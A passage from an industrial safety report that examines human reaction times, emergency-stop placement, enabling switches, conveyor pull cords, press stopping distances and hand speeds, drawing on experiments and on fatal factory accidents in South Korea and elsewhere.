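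Fukaya compared these times with a limit of half a second, roughly the time a robot moving at 1 metre per second takes to travel the length of an arm. In the arithmetic condition, the average plus three standard deviations was 0.56 seconds for the young group and 0.86 seconds for the older one. This is a strict test, but if the times follow a bell curve, about a third of the older group's responses still took longer than half a second, compared with about 1% of the young group's. The half second also has to include the time the robot takes to stop, so the real proportions of responses that were too slow would be higher. Some robots at the time could reach 6 metres per second, and Fukaya concluded that even young people could not avoid those.

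People noticed the movement faster by touch than by sight, whether or not they had another task. Fukaya attributes this to the moving arm pushing or pulling the hand resting on it, which gets the person's attention even if they have stopped monitoring the arm. Sound was a much worse cue. In a preliminary experiment with a smaller robot, in a room about as noisy as an office, people who had to listen for the motor missed the start altogether in 30% of trials at 50 cm and 50% at 150 cm.

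Fukaya recommended safety devices that monitor the machine in place of the person, which this report calls automatic stops. Fukaya preferred this to having employers select fast older workers, because even those workers could not be expected to stay alert indefinitely.

### Noticing that a large machine has started to move

A person may also take a long time to notice that a machine is moving. Sammarco, Gallagher and colleagues (2012) studied this at NIOSH with continuous mining machines in *A visual warning system to reduce struck-by or pinning accidents*. These machines are tracked vehicles about 11 metres long that cut coal. The operator walks nearby with a remote control and can end up between the machine and the mine wall. The machines were involved in 33 deaths in the United States between 1984 and March 2011, 30 of which occurred while the machine was moving forwards, reversing or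 pivoting.

The researchers fitted red lights around a machine, filmed it, and showed the film to 36 NIOSH employees in three age groups. The participants read aloud letters that appeared at two places on the machine, to imitate how an operator has to watch the cutting head and the power cable. They held down a mouse button and let go when they noticed a movement or a warning light.

| Movement | No lights | With lights |
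|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | 1.96 s | 0.49 s (flashing) |
| Pivoting, seen from the rear | 2.23 s | 0.47 s (flashing or directional) |
| Conveyor swinging sideways | 0.65 s | 0.41 s (flashing) |

At its faster speed of 33 cm/s, the machine travels about 65 cm in the 1.96 seconds that people took to notice it without lights. Flashing lights cut that distance to about 16 cm. The difference of nearly half a metre matters in a narrow mine tunnel. Neither distance includes how far the machine travels while the operator decides what to do and reaches for a control.

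The 1.96 seconds may include some machine lag as well as the participants' own delay, so it should not be read as the time people need to perceive a movement that has already begun. The clock started when the machine received the command to move, which is also when the lights came on. Any lag before the tracks turned therefore added to the time measured without lights. Operators would still benefit from the lights' earlier warning.

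Even so, two seconds is hard to reconcile with the 50 to 300 milliseconds for perception in Helander's model. The model's times seem to suit a person already looking at the moving part. A miner watching the power cable must first notice that something else has changed.

Age made no significant difference in the mining study, which seems to contradict Fukaya. But the oldest mining participant was 61, younger than anyone in Fukaya's older group, and all the mining participants had passed tests of visual sharpness, contrast, colour and peripheral vision. They also had an easier task, reading letters aloud instead of doing arithmetic. Both results could be right if age slows people mainly after their early sixties and when they have a demanding task. This is only a plausible guess, because one study had nine older people and the other had twelve.

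### From the laboratory to a real emergency

Laboratory times are probably shorter than those in most real emergencies, because the subjects knew that something would go wrong. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, gave subjects the most warning. Collins told them that the robot was newly installed and malfunctioned often, had them practise 20 emergency stops, and placed them behind a plywood barrier out of its reach. That was reasonable for timing the movement of the hand to the button, but the time taken to notice a fault under these conditions would be a poor guide to ordinary work.

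Signal detection theory can be used to estimate roughly how much expectation matters. In Helander's pilot, roughly one movement in eight was an overrun, so there were about seven safe movements for each dangerous one. If one movement in 1,000 is dangerous at a factory, the ratio is 999 to one. If misses and false alarms have the same consequences in both settings, the best criterion for judging a movement dangerous is more than 100 times as strict at the factory as in the laboratory. Helander and Karwan warned that test signals sent often would soon stop being unexpected. Sending them rarely would require very long sessions to collect a handful of measurements.

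Long waits seem to slow people's reactions even when they know what is coming. In Fukaya's preliminary experiment, people with a hand already on the button reacted in 0.39 seconds on average when the robot started within ten seconds and they had nothing else to do. When they read a book and waited two to three minutes, they took 0.61 seconds. The book accounts for some of the delay, but Fukaya also found slower reactions after two minutes in people who only monitored the robot. Workers may go months without seeing a dangerous movement. Fukaya notes that managers of inspection work deliberately mix in defective items to keep inspectors alert, but few employers would deliberately make a robot move dangerously to keep workers alert.

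It is less clear how the subjects' safety affected their reactions. Fear might speed up a reaction, make a person jump back instead of pressing the emergency stop, or keep them from acting at all. Fukaya replaced the small robot from the preliminary experiment partly because it did not seem dangerous to people, but even the larger one could reach only the subjects' outstretched hands.

Few researchers have studied how quickly people notice danger and react. Beauchamp and Stobbe (1995), in *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications*, found only 11 studies of human performance around robots. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* has one of the more useful designs because it recorded how often nine young men failed to respond to an unexpected movement, which an average reaction time leaves out. It also recorded how far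 the arm travelled when they did respond.

Virtual reality might now allow a better test. Haney, Ammons and Choi's *Effects of robot arm design and movement speed during human-robot interaction* studied trust, perceived safety and behaviour in 56 people working beside a simulated robot arm. In a similar experiment, the arm could malfunction once, without warning, after an hour of normal work. Each person would supply only one measurement, so the experiment would need many people, but the simulated arm could not injure them.

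### Startle, freezing and the enabling switch

*Emergency stop switch and enabling switch*, by Nobuhiro, Fukui and colleagues, engineers at the Japanese switch manufacturer IDEC, describes how they expect an operator to react when a robot they are running by hand does something dangerous. The shocked operator no longer intends to run the robot but does not yet intend to stop it. Only after recovering do they think of the emergency stop, look for it, reach for it and press it. Helander's model has no separate term for this brief freeze between the shock and the decision to press. The engineers inferred this sequence from the task and did not measure anyone, and they give no duration for the freeze. Their company also sells the alternative they recommend, so their account is a plausible hypothesis rather than evidence of how long people freeze.

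The alternative is an enabling switch, which the operator has to hold for the robot to move. The older, two-position type let the robot run when squeezed and stopped it when released, which works if a frightened person lets go. But some people tighten their grip instead, which keeps the robot running. A note in the US robot safety standard, quoted in *Operation of enabling switches*, cites tests in which people in an emergency either released an object or held on tighter. It is harder to establish how many people do each. Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* refers to studies and anecdotes in which "many people" gripped harder, but gives no proportion.

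A three-position switch lets the robot move only while the operator squeezes it lightly, which closes a circuit. Letting go or squeezing hard opens the circuit and stops the robot. Epson's *Enable Switch* instructions for a current teach pendant label the hard-squeeze position "panic". The operator does not have to recognise the danger, choose a response or find a button, so most of the decision and movement time disappears. The switch still depends on a change in grip, however, so the robot keeps moving if the operator freezes with their grip unchanged.

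An enabling switch can stop a machine without anyone deciding to stop it, so this report does not count it as an emergency stop. Nobuhiro, Hidaka and colleagues argue in *Emergency Stop Switch and Enabling Switch* that a teach pendant needs both, and describe situations in which each is more useful. If the operator notices the danger only at the last moment, they will probably be too late to press an emergency stop, but their startled hand may still operate the enabling switch. If the operator faints, they cannot press anything, but their limp hand releases the enabling switch. The emergency stop is more useful when the operator sees trouble early or when the robot is moving towards somebody else. In either case the operator may not be startled, and the robot will keep moving until they decide to stop it.

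## Where the stop is and who can reach it

Once someone has decided to stop a machine, reaching an emergency stop within arm's length usually takes them less than half a second if they are free to move. A better-placed button saves a small part of that time. If the machine has caught them, a stop that was within reach may now be too far away, and they then depend on somebody else being close enough to use it.

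### Distance and button size

Fitts's law gives the time a person takes to move a hand to a target. Helander and colleagues use this version of it for stop buttons:

Tm = Im × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

Tm is the movement time, D the distance from the hand to the button, S the size of the button and Im a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the distance adds roughly the same amount of time. Only the ratio of distance to size matters, so doubling the width of the button saves as much time as halving the distance.

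| Distance to the button | Width of the button | Movement time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 4 cm | 0.17–0.30 s |
| 40 cm | 4 cm | 0.24–0.41 s |
| 80 cm | 4 cm | 0.31–0.52 s |
| 80 cm | 8 cm | 0.24–0.41 s |

A person takes 0.13 to 0.23 seconds longer to reach a 4 cm button 80 cm away than one 20 cm away. A robot arm moving at 25 cm/s travels 3 to 6 cm in that extra time. The formula describes a single aimed hand movement, so it doesn't apply if the person has to turn round, take a step or look for the button.

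Collins timed the hand's movement directly, on a mock teach pendant with ten possible button positions and two button sizes. Twelve men aged 21 to 30, none of whom had worked with robots in industry, held three fingers on a touch pad while they watched a robot. When it moved erratically, they lifted their fingers and hit the emergency stop. The timer started when the fingers left the pad, so the times exclude how long the men took to notice the movement and decide to react. Each man made 60 stops, three for every combination of position and size.

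| Side of the pendant | 1-inch button | Half-inch button |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.110–0.121 s | 0.120–0.138 s |
| Right | 0.138–0.142 s | 0.144–0.147 s |
| Left | 0.147–0.158 s | 0.164–0.169 s |
| Top | 0.156–0.163 s | 0.163–0.167 s |

Collins thinks the front was fastest because the hand could go straight there, whereas it had to change direction on the way to the other sides. He recommended putting the emergency stop on the same face as the other keys and making it wider than half an inch.

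These differences are real but small. The slowest position for the large button took 0.053 seconds longer than the fastest, and in that time a robot arm moving at 25 cm/s travels 1.3 cm. In Sugimoto's experiment, the standard deviation of people's reaction times was about 0.45 seconds, more than eight times as long. Moving the button to the front of the pendant would therefore help only when the arm would otherwise travel about a centimetre too far and hit the person.

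Button size also mattered less than Fitts's law predicts. For a button at least an inch away, increasing the diameter from half an inch to an inch should save at least 50 milliseconds, but Collins's subjects saved between 2 and 17. Perhaps they struck the button with several fingers at once, which would make a small button easier to hit than its diameter implies.

Collins's subjects had the pendant in one hand and the other hand ready on the touch pad. A programmer who has put the pendant down to adjust a part has to find it and pick it up, which could easily take a second or more. Even with the pendant in hand, the operator may reach for the wrong place. At the factory that Helander and Karwan visited, two robot models from the same manufacturer did similar work but had pendants with very different layouts, which the operators found confusing. Using the same layout on both would probably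 save more time than finding the best position for the stop button on either.

### Quick presses and sure presses

A fast press won't stop the machine if the hand misses the button or doesn't push it far enough. An ergonomic experiment in the 1980s timed successful presses and counted failed ones. People were slower to press a button with a protective surround than one without, and failed to operate it more often. A mushroom-shaped button 3 inches across did better than a 7/8-inch button without a surround, and changing the surface of the mushroom head reduced failures under adverse conditions.

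Plants fit surrounds around stop buttons because people press the buttons by accident. In the forum post *Stop Control Pushbutton Guarding*, an engineer describes a line where workers kept hitting an ordinary stop button as they grabbed cartons. The engineer wanted to replace the button with a flush one or one with a surround. The plant's safety department objected, citing the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, which calls for stop buttons that stick out or have a mushroom head. Moving the button a little further from the cartons might have satisfied both sides.

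A similar attempt to avoid unwanted stops contributed to a death in Quebec, which Chinniah describes in the proceedings of the *8th International Conference Safety of Industrial Automated Systems* (DGUV, 2015). A pressure-sensitive safety bar on a printing press kept stopping the machine as the bar accelerated, so somebody fitted a stiffer spring. Later an operator pressed the bar to stop the press, but not hard enough for the new spring, and reached in while the press was still running. This was a routine stop, but someone pressing the bar in an emergency could also have failed to stop the press.

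Ikeda, Saito and Suzuki, in the same DGUV proceedings, point out that an emergency stop has to be both quick and sure to operate, and that these two requirements conflict. *Study of the optimal placement of the emergency stop device* (Suzuki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2016) also treats the position of the button as a compromise between them.

Whether a quick jab or a firm press is better depends on the time available. Suppose a jab takes 0.4 seconds but fails one time in ten, while a firm press takes 0.6 seconds and always works. If the person has 0.5 seconds left, only the jab can help. With 0.7 seconds, the firm press is better, because someone whose jab fails has no time to try again. With two seconds, they would have time to see that the machine is still moving and press again.

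Ikeda and colleagues built an apparatus that could measure both qualities. It films the hand with pairs of cameras, so it can distinguish a press that missed the button from one that touched it without pushing it all the way in. Their first tests measured only speed. A standing subject waited for a lamp 1.5 metres in front of him to light, then pressed a button whose height, distance and angle the researchers could change.

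One subject tried nine positions and was slower when the button was further from his hand's starting point. He was slower still with low buttons, which the researchers link to how far he had to look down from the signal lamp. Five men then tried a wider range of positions. In one example, with the button at shoulder height, it took 0.71 seconds to notice the lamp and press the button at full arm's length, and 0.44 seconds when the button was half a metre closer. When only the tilt changed, a button at 45 degrees was the fastest in more than 80% of trials, but the advantage was no longer clear when other conditions also varied.

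The difference of 0.27 seconds is about five times the largest difference between positions on Collins's pendant. In that time, a robot arm moving at 25 cm/s travels another 7 cm or so. Placement can therefore save more time with fixed buttons, which may be anywhere from next to the operator's hand to the far side of the machine.

Ikeda and colleagues found few specific rules on where to place emergency stops. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) calls for them to be at least 0.6 metres above the floor. More detailed guidelines for semiconductor equipment put the button about 0.84 to 1.64 metres high and within 3 metres of where the person works. Three metres may be close enough for someone who is free to move, since they could walk it briskly in about two seconds, but a person with one hand caught in the rollers cannot walk to the button.

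### When the machine has caught one arm

Durante (2019), in *Tools and Biomechanical Modeling Use in Legal Disputes*, describes a court case about a worker whose right arm went between two motorised rollers on a thread production line. Two devices on the line could stop the rollers: hinged guides next to them and a set of guide plates about 75 cm away. Both were for controlling production, and neither was an emergency stop. A court-appointed expert nevertheless held the worker largely responsible because she had not lifted the hinged guides promptly.

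A consultant for the worker then made a three-dimensional model of the line and placed a dummy of her height, 1.6 metres, in it. Her trapped arm was holding the hinged guide down against the lower roller, so she couldn't have lifted it. The guide plates were 1.1 metres from her left shoulder, and her free left arm was only 0.705 metres long to the fingertips.

The consultant was working for one side in the dispute, but the conclusion about the guide plates doesn't depend on precise measurements. Arm length in the model is 44% of height, so a worker would have to be about 2.5 metres tall for her arm to span 1.1 metres. This is only a rough check, because a taller worker's shoulder would also have been in a slightly different place. For someone with one arm in the machine, the relevant distance is from the opposite shoulder. A designer who measured from the rollers instead would have found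 the plates 75 cm away and might have thought them reachable.

The same problem occurred at a South Korean sandwich factory in October 2022, when a 23-year-old worker reached into an open mixer to loosen some sauce and the blades caught her right arm. The emergency stop was on a panel about 108 cm from the mixing container, and she could not reach it while the blades held her. The blades turned her round and pulled her upper body into the sauce, where she suffocated. Asia Economy's *The Moment Their Bodies Were Trapped in the Machines* (2025) reconstructs her death and two others at factories of the bakery company SPC.

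Medical experts told the newspaper that she might have had only about a minute before losing consciousness. Her team leader saw the accident and called for help, but the rescue effort began roughly nine minutes after the blades caught her. Stopping the mixer was also not enough, because somebody still had to lift her out of the sauce.

A free hand doesn't help if the person cannot see the danger or the stop. In August 2023, at another SPC factory, a worker was leaning between a dough lift and the machine it fed when a colleague pressed the button that lowered the bowl and walked away. The bowl came down at 11.5 cm/s, slower than the strictest robot speed limit of the 1980s. A full descent took 20 seconds, which would normally be enough time to get clear or stop the lift, but the worker didn't see the bowl coming, no alarm sounded, and the emergency stop was hidden from her behind a pillar.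 The bowl's carrier crushed her against the other machine.

Some designers put the stop where the machine would pull or hold the victim. Examples include the feed control bar around a wood chipper's opening, the cables inside some chippers that a person can grab as a last resort, and a stop button on a fishing winch.

### Pull cords on conveyors

On a long conveyor with a stop button every 20 metres, a person could still be 10 metres from the nearest one. Most workplaces with very long conveyors therefore run a cord beside the belt that triggers an emergency stop when pulled. This solves much of the distance problem, provided the cord is in good condition and the person has a hand free.

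Seo, Park and Baek (2019), in *Improvement of Application Criteria of Pull Code Switch for Conveyor Accident Prevention*, measured how hard and how far people had to pull emergency-stop cords on conveyors at 15 South Korean workplaces, and compared the results with foreign standards. South Korea's safety rules set no limits on either, although conveyors injured an estimated 2,515 people there from 2013 to 2017.

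| | Pulling force | Movement of the cord |
|---|---|---|
| IEC limit | 200 N | 400 mm |
| European conveyor standard | 125 N | 300 mm |
| Range across the 15 workplaces | 20.5–195.9 N | 130–390 mm |
| Median workplace | 41.2 N | 280 mm |

All 15 cords met the IEC limits, but seven failed the stricter European ones. At one workplace a person would have had to pull with 196 newtons, about the force needed to lift 20 kg. At six others the force was modest, but the cord had to move 30 cm or more. The longest pull measured was 39 cm, more than half the length of the arm in Durante's model. Someone standing beside the belt can pull the cord that far, but someone pinned against the frame by the belt may not have the room.

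Cords may be worse at other workplaces, because all of these had been through an official safety inspection, and Seo and colleagues suspect that some had adjusted their cords beforehand to pass. Even so, the researchers found damaged or broken cords wrapped in tape at some of the workplaces.

People may also hesitate to pull a cord that works. Conveyors often run in series, so stopping one can halt the whole process, and workplaces told the researchers that this was expensive. A manufacturer of the switches said employers needed to make workers feel able to pull the cord boldly. Robot operators can face the same pressure to keep the line moving.

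South Korean rules let employers leave out covers and fences along the rollers that support the belt if there was a working pull cord. Canadian mining rules do not accept a cord as a substitute for a fence or barricade, and Seo and colleagues recommended the same rule for South Korea. The case for this is strong because a cord gives no protection until someone pulls it.

### What a coworker can do in time

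The third SPC death happened in May 2025, at three in the morning. An automatic lubricant sprayer had broken on a spiral conveyor that cooled bread, so a 55-year-old worker crawled under the running machine to apply lubricant by hand. The belt caught her hand. The machine was 6 metres wide and had no emergency stop underneath. Asia Economy reported that the button was on the outer side. A coworker saw her and quickly stopped the belt, but by then it had pulled her arm, shoulder and chest into a gap of about 10 cm. Medical experts thought she would probably have survived if it had pulled in only her arm.

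The coworker therefore had to press the stop in the time the belt took to draw in an arm. The table shows this time for a 70 cm arm at several illustrative pulling speeds. It allows 0.7 seconds to react and press a stop within arm's length, as in the test by Ikeda and colleagues, and another 3.3 seconds if the coworker has to run 10 metres. These times leave out the machine's run-down after the stop is pressed and any delay from the coworker's shock.

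| Speed of the pull | Time to draw in the arm | Stop within arm's length | Coworker 10 m from the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm/s | 7 s | in time | in time |
| 50 cm/s | 1.4 s | in time | too late |
| 200 cm/s | 0.35 s | too late | too late |

"In time" here means soon enough to keep the torso out of the machine. The arm may still be badly injured, so most of these successes would only reduce the severity of an injury. Moving the stop closer changes the result only at the middle speed. On a slower machine, even a distant coworker can reach the stop in time if they notice, and on a much faster one, even a person with a hand next to the button is too late.

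The cooling conveyor moved slowly, so a stop the worker could reach from underneath might have saved her life, if she had a free hand and thought to use it.

The best-known South Korean case of a lone worker is Kim Yong-gyun, a 24-year-old contractor who died in December 2018 while inspecting a coal conveyor at the Taean power station. The Korea Times (2018) argued in an editorial that the main problem was his working alone at night, with nobody to control the belt when it caught him. Two people were supposed to do such inspections. The South China Morning Post reported that labour activists said a second person could have saved his life by turning off the conveyor.

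Their claim is plausible but depends on how fast the belt pulled Kim in and how far the second person would have been from a cord. There is also a more general case for a partner because, as Seo and colleagues point out, a belt can hold a lone worker in a position where they cannot operate the stop, however good the cord is. After the accident, the government announced that workers would inspect running coal conveyors in pairs, and that they would do jobs close to dangerous equipment, such as clearing fallen coal, only with the equipment stopped. The second measure is more valuable because it doesn't require anyone to react.

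A lathe killed another contractor at Taean in June 2025. He too was working alone, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that he was found trapped in the machine. The Korean Confederation of Trade Unions argued in *김용균 없는 김용균법 무력화되고 있는 공공기관 안전관리지침이 김충현 노동자를 죽였다* that he would still be alive if somebody had been beside him or the safety devices had worked properly.

The union's own figures make the first half of that argument doubtful. It says the lathe was turning 780 times a minute, or 13 times a second. If a sleeve winds round a part 5 cm thick without slipping, the lathe takes in about 2 metres of cloth a second (the bottom row of the table). A colleague with a hand on the emergency stop would probably have been too late to prevent a serious injury, although they could have stopped the lathe sooner and called for help.

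A guard on the rotating part would have been better protection than an emergency stop. The lathe had a cover to stop flying metal chips but nothing to keep a worker from being wound in, according to *발전소 비정규직 노동자 죽음 부른 위험의 외주화* (2025), an article from the public service and transport workers' union (공공운수노조).

Having a partner does not guarantee a worker's safety on other machines either. Asia Economy's *Worker Trapped and Killed in Logistics Equipment at Yeosu National Industrial Complex* describes the death of a worker who was inspecting machinery with a colleague. The colleague was the first to see the accident and told the company, which called the emergency services. Two people inspecting a machine may be several metres apart and looking in different directions. A partner is much more useful standing beside the stop and only watching, as the dancer's partner did in the robot workshop,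 but an employer has to pay a second person to do that.

Coworkers can also cause accidents. Another worker's actions contributed to 23 of the 106 serious accidents that Chinniah analyses in the DGUV proceedings. In 14 of those 23, the other worker started the machine without knowing that somebody was in the danger zone. These figures don't include accidents that coworkers prevented.

In one of the 23 accidents, someone had halted the machine with the emergency stop. A coworker then reset the stop, not realising that this would restart the machine. Under ISO's rules, resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine.

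## Machines that keep moving and injuries too fast for a button

An emergency stop cuts a machine's power, but the moving parts can still injure people until friction or a brake brings the machine to rest. Other injuries happen before anyone could press a button. An automatic stop can respond much sooner than a person, but it still depends on how quickly the machine can brake.

### Stored energy and run-down time

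The kinetic energy of a spinning part is:

E = ½ × I × ω²

I is the part's moment of inertia, which depends on its mass and how far that mass lies from the axis, and ω is its speed of rotation. A part that spins twice as fast stores four times the energy. With the same steady braking force, it takes twice as long and four times as many turns to stop.

Suppose a table saw has a steel blade 25 cm across that weighs 0.8 kg and turns 4,000 times a minute. The blade stores about 570 joules, roughly the energy of a 58 kg person who has fallen one metre. If friction alone stops the blade in ten seconds, it removes that energy at an average of 57 watts. To stop the blade in 5 milliseconds, a brake would have to remove the energy at about 114 kilowatts (150 horsepower), many times the power of the saw's motor.

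Some people are injured during run-down. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's 2023 proposed rule, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, describes operators brushing debris off the table while the blade is still spinning after shutoff. But in a 2014–2015 study that the commission cites, only about 2.4% of blade-contact injuries involved a blade that was not running or had just been switched off. Most people touch the blade while cutting, before anyone has tried to stop it.

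### Presses that cannot stop in mid-stroke

A mechanical power press stamps sheet metal by driving a heavy ram down onto a shaped tool called a die. An electric motor keeps a flywheel turning, and the operator engages a clutch that connects the flywheel to the ram. These presses typically close with 30 to 600 tons of force and run at 125 to 1,000 strokes a minute, according to Garnett, Davis and colleagues in *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*.

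The clutch determines whether anyone can stop a stroke partway through. A full-revolution clutch stays engaged until the ram has gone down and come back up, so an emergency stop can prevent the next stroke but can't halt the current one. A part-revolution clutch can disengage while the ram is moving down, and a brake then stops the ram. Because the ram is heavy, it still travels some distance before it stops.

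Even at 125 strokes a minute, a full stroke takes 0.48 seconds and the downward half takes about 0.24 seconds. In the reaction experiments, people whose only task was to watch a robot needed about that long to press a button they were already holding. An operator who sees the ram coming down on their fingers would therefore usually be too late, even on a part-revolution press.

A fault can also lengthen the time a press takes to stop. Saito's *A Study on a Procedure for Determining the Protective Stopping Time* examines servo presses, in which a programmable motor controls the ram. The Japanese standard requires manufacturers to use the longest stopping time that any single fault can cause. It doesn't specify which components and failures to consider, so manufacturers have interpreted the requirement differently. Saito worked out example procedures with six manufacturers.

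### Stopped but still trapped

A stopped machine can still press on the person it has caught. If a part-revolution press stops with the ram on someone's hand, the brake that stopped the ram also holds it there. On a hydraulic machine, closing the valves can trap pressurised fluid behind the moving part. Springs that push two rollers together keep pushing after the rollers stop turning, and a sleeve wound tightly round a shaft stays tight.

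A small force is enough to do further harm. Peak blood pressure in a healthy adult is about 120 mmHg, or 16 kilopascals. Over an area of 10 square centimetres, that is 16 newtons, the weight of 1.6 kg. A stopped roller that presses harder than this may keep blood out of the tissue beneath it until somebody separates the rollers.

A full-revolution press, by contrast, can complete its stroke and crush the hand, but the ram then rises and frees it. The crushing is usually the worst of the injury, so this is not a reason to prefer such presses. In an emergency, the ram should stop if it hasn't yet touched the hand, but after contact it may be better for it to go back up. A plain emergency stop only halts the machine, so rescuers then need a safe way to reverse it or release the pressure.

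### How far away the danger has to be

Engineers who design automatic stops work out how far a hand can travel before the machine comes to rest. Jensen and Stobbe (2016), in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, show where the usual rule comes from. The hand must take longer to reach the danger than the machine takes to stop. If the hand moves at a constant speed S, it takes D ÷ S to cover the distance D, so D must be greater than S × T, where T is the total stopping time. For a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when something blocks one, international standards add an allowance C:

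D = S × T + C

The allowance covers how far fingers can get past the beams before the curtain detects them. S is usually 1.6 metres per second.

Suppose a light curtain takes 0.03 seconds to respond, the press controls take 0.02 seconds and the brake takes 0.15 seconds. The total is 0.2 seconds, in which a hand travels 32 cm. With an allowance of 13 cm, the curtain has to be at least 45 cm from the die.

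If a coworker had to see the hand and hit an emergency stop instead, the response time would rise from the curtain's 0.03 seconds to 0.53 seconds, the average in Sugimoto's robot experiment. The hand would travel 1.12 metres before the press stopped, even without the allowance. Few operators stand that far from the die, so the coworker would nearly always be too late.

The stopping time matters just as much for the light curtain. If a worn brake takes 0.25 seconds instead of 0.15, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels another 16 cm, and a curtain installed at exactly 45 cm no longer protects the person reaching in. It therefore makes sense to base the distance on the slowest stop that a fault could cause.

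The same rule applies to presses that the operator starts with two buttons, one for each hand. The danger is "after-reach", in which the operator starts the ram, notices that the metal is crooked, and reaches in to straighten it. *Investigation of the after-reach hazard in two-hand controlled power press operations* (Pizatella, Etherton and colleagues, 1983) cites an estimate of about 2,000 amputations a year among US press operators, to which after-reach contributes. An emergency stop does little to prevent these after-reach injuries, because an operator who reaches in to save a part doesn't yet see an emergency.

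On a part-revolution press with two-hand control, letting go of either button stops the ram, so T is the stopping time. On a full-revolution press, T has to be the time until the die closes. At 125 strokes a minute the downstroke takes 0.24 seconds, which gives a distance of 38 cm. But if the clutch can engage at only one point on the flywheel, the flywheel may have to make almost a full turn before the ram starts to move. In the worst case, T rises to 0.72 seconds and the distance to 1.15 metres.

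### People who reach faster than the rule allows

The figure of 1.6 metres per second comes from an experiment that Löbl published in Germany in 1935. According to Garnett and colleagues, five men made 79 reaches from a pair of levers to a target. The fastest man's hand moved at 1.58 metres per second, which Löbl rounded up and took to be about the limit of human speed. OSHA adopted the figure in 1974, after dropping a rule that kept operators' hands out of the die altogether.

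Later experiments have found many people who reach faster. The most relevant is a 1987 study by Pizatella and Moll, because it tested 60 machine operators, nearly all of whom ran a press in their jobs. They worked at a simulated press until, at random moments, a mechanism knocked the part out of place and they had to reach in quickly. Jensen and Stobbe report that 40% of the operators could reach faster than the limit of 1.6 metres per second. Garnett and colleagues quote an average of 1.34 metres per second from the same study, with a standard deviation of 0.68. If the speeds followed a bell curve, about 35% would be above the limit, which fits the reported 40%.

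| Study | Participants | Hand speed | Faster than 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Löbl | 5 men | 1.58 m/s (fastest) | none |
| Pizatella and colleagues | 8 male office and laboratory staff | 0.94 m/s (low buttons), 1.32 m/s (high buttons), averages | some, from the high buttons only |
| Pizatella and Moll | 60 machine operators | 1.34 m/s, average | about 40% |
| Jensen and Stobbe | 9 male engineering students | 1.59 and 2.24 m/s, averages at two button positions | 56% and 89% |
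| Garnett and colleagues | 60 students aged 19 to 30 | 1.24 m/s (low buttons), 2.18 m/s (high buttons), medians | under 5% (low), over 90% (high) |

Pizatella and Moll used only each person's fastest reach out of four in each trial position, and the formula fails only if somebody reaches in after starting the press, moves that fast, and has buttons close to the minimum distance. The 40% is therefore not the share of operators who will be injured. But an operator can lose a hand in one such reach, so a rule that is safe only for typical reaches is not good enough.

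Some of the differences between studies come from when timing began. Pizatella and colleagues started timing when the person pressed the buttons, so their times include noticing that the part had moved. Jensen and Stobbe started when the hand left the button, which gives a higher speed for the same reach. The first method suits a full-revolution press, whose die starts closing once the operator has pressed the buttons, while the second suits a part-revolution press, which begins to stop when the operator lets go.

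The height of the buttons matters too. In the experiment by Garnett and colleagues, students reached much faster from shoulder height than from waist height. From a high button, the hand moves down in a fairly direct line, but from a low one it has to back away and rise over the edge of the press. To protect 95% of the students when they reached from the high buttons, S would have to be 2.83 metres per second. With a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, that would raise the minimum distance from 32 cm to 57 cm.

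These students faced no danger, practised the movement and started on a spoken signal. Real operators might be more cautious or have a less direct path to the die. Still, several experiments using different methods have found people who exceed the limit, so it is hard to defend as a maximum.

Jensen and Stobbe also found that the hand moves faster on average when it has further to go, because it spends more of the reach near top speed. By their equations, the average student's hand speed exceeded 1.6 metres per second once the buttons were about 42 to 48 cm from the die. Moving the buttons back therefore adds less time than the formula predicts. The error is largest for presses that stop slowly, because they need the longest distances.

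Light curtains don't avoid the problem. Garnett and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment by Katoh and colleagues in which men in their twenties and men in their fifties both moved faster than 1.6 metres per second when using a press with a presence sensor.

### Drive shafts and saw blades

Many tractors power attached machines through a drive shaft that turns 540 times a minute, or nine times a second. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that even a smooth rotating shaft can grip clothing and pull in an arm, and that bolts or other projections make it more dangerous.

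If the shaft is 8 cm across and the cloth does not slip, the shaft winds in about 2.3 metres of cloth a second. It would wind in a 70 cm sleeve in 0.31 seconds. An average press in Sugimoto's experiment took 0.53 seconds, and in that time the shaft would make almost five turns and wind in 1.2 metres. The person would also have to be standing next to the control, which on a tractor may be several steps away. Even after the control is pressed, the shaft takes time to stop, and a heavy rotor in the attached machine may keep it turning.

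This is a calculation, since accidents are seldom timed. Real entanglements vary because cloth can slip or tear, and a person whose sleeve rips may escape even if the machine keeps running. If the cloth holds, an emergency stop could at best limit the injury.

A table saw blade injures people faster still. In UL's *Table Saw Hazard Study on Finger Injuries Due to Blade Contact* (2014), researchers at the safety-testing company took a cut 4 mm deep as the boundary between a simple wound and a complex one. Deeper cuts can damage nerves, arteries or tendons and require surgery. The time it takes to reach that depth is roughly 4 mm divided by the speed at which the hand moves into the blade:

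| Hand speed | Time to a 4 mm cut | Distance the hand moves in 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 m/s | 11 ms | 7 cm |
| 1 m/s | 4 ms | 20 cm |
| 2.5 m/s | 1.6 ms | 50 cm |

The fastest average in the reaction experiments was about 0.2 seconds, for people touching a robot as it moved. Even that is almost 20 times too slow at the lowest speed in the table. In 0.2 seconds, the hand could have moved 7 cm, far more than the thickness of a finger.

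Sources disagree about how fast a hand is likely to approach a saw blade, but no one could press an emergency stop in time at any of the speeds they give. CPSC cites data from the inventor of the main blade-braking system suggesting that hands rarely approach faster than 0.368 metres per second. UL chose 1 metre per second as typical of contacts that caused simple cuts on saws with that system. It also concluded from simple experiments, in which people reached over a saw, that speeds of 2.5 to 3 metres per second were possible, for instance when somebody lunges for a falling board.

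### Saws that sense a hand

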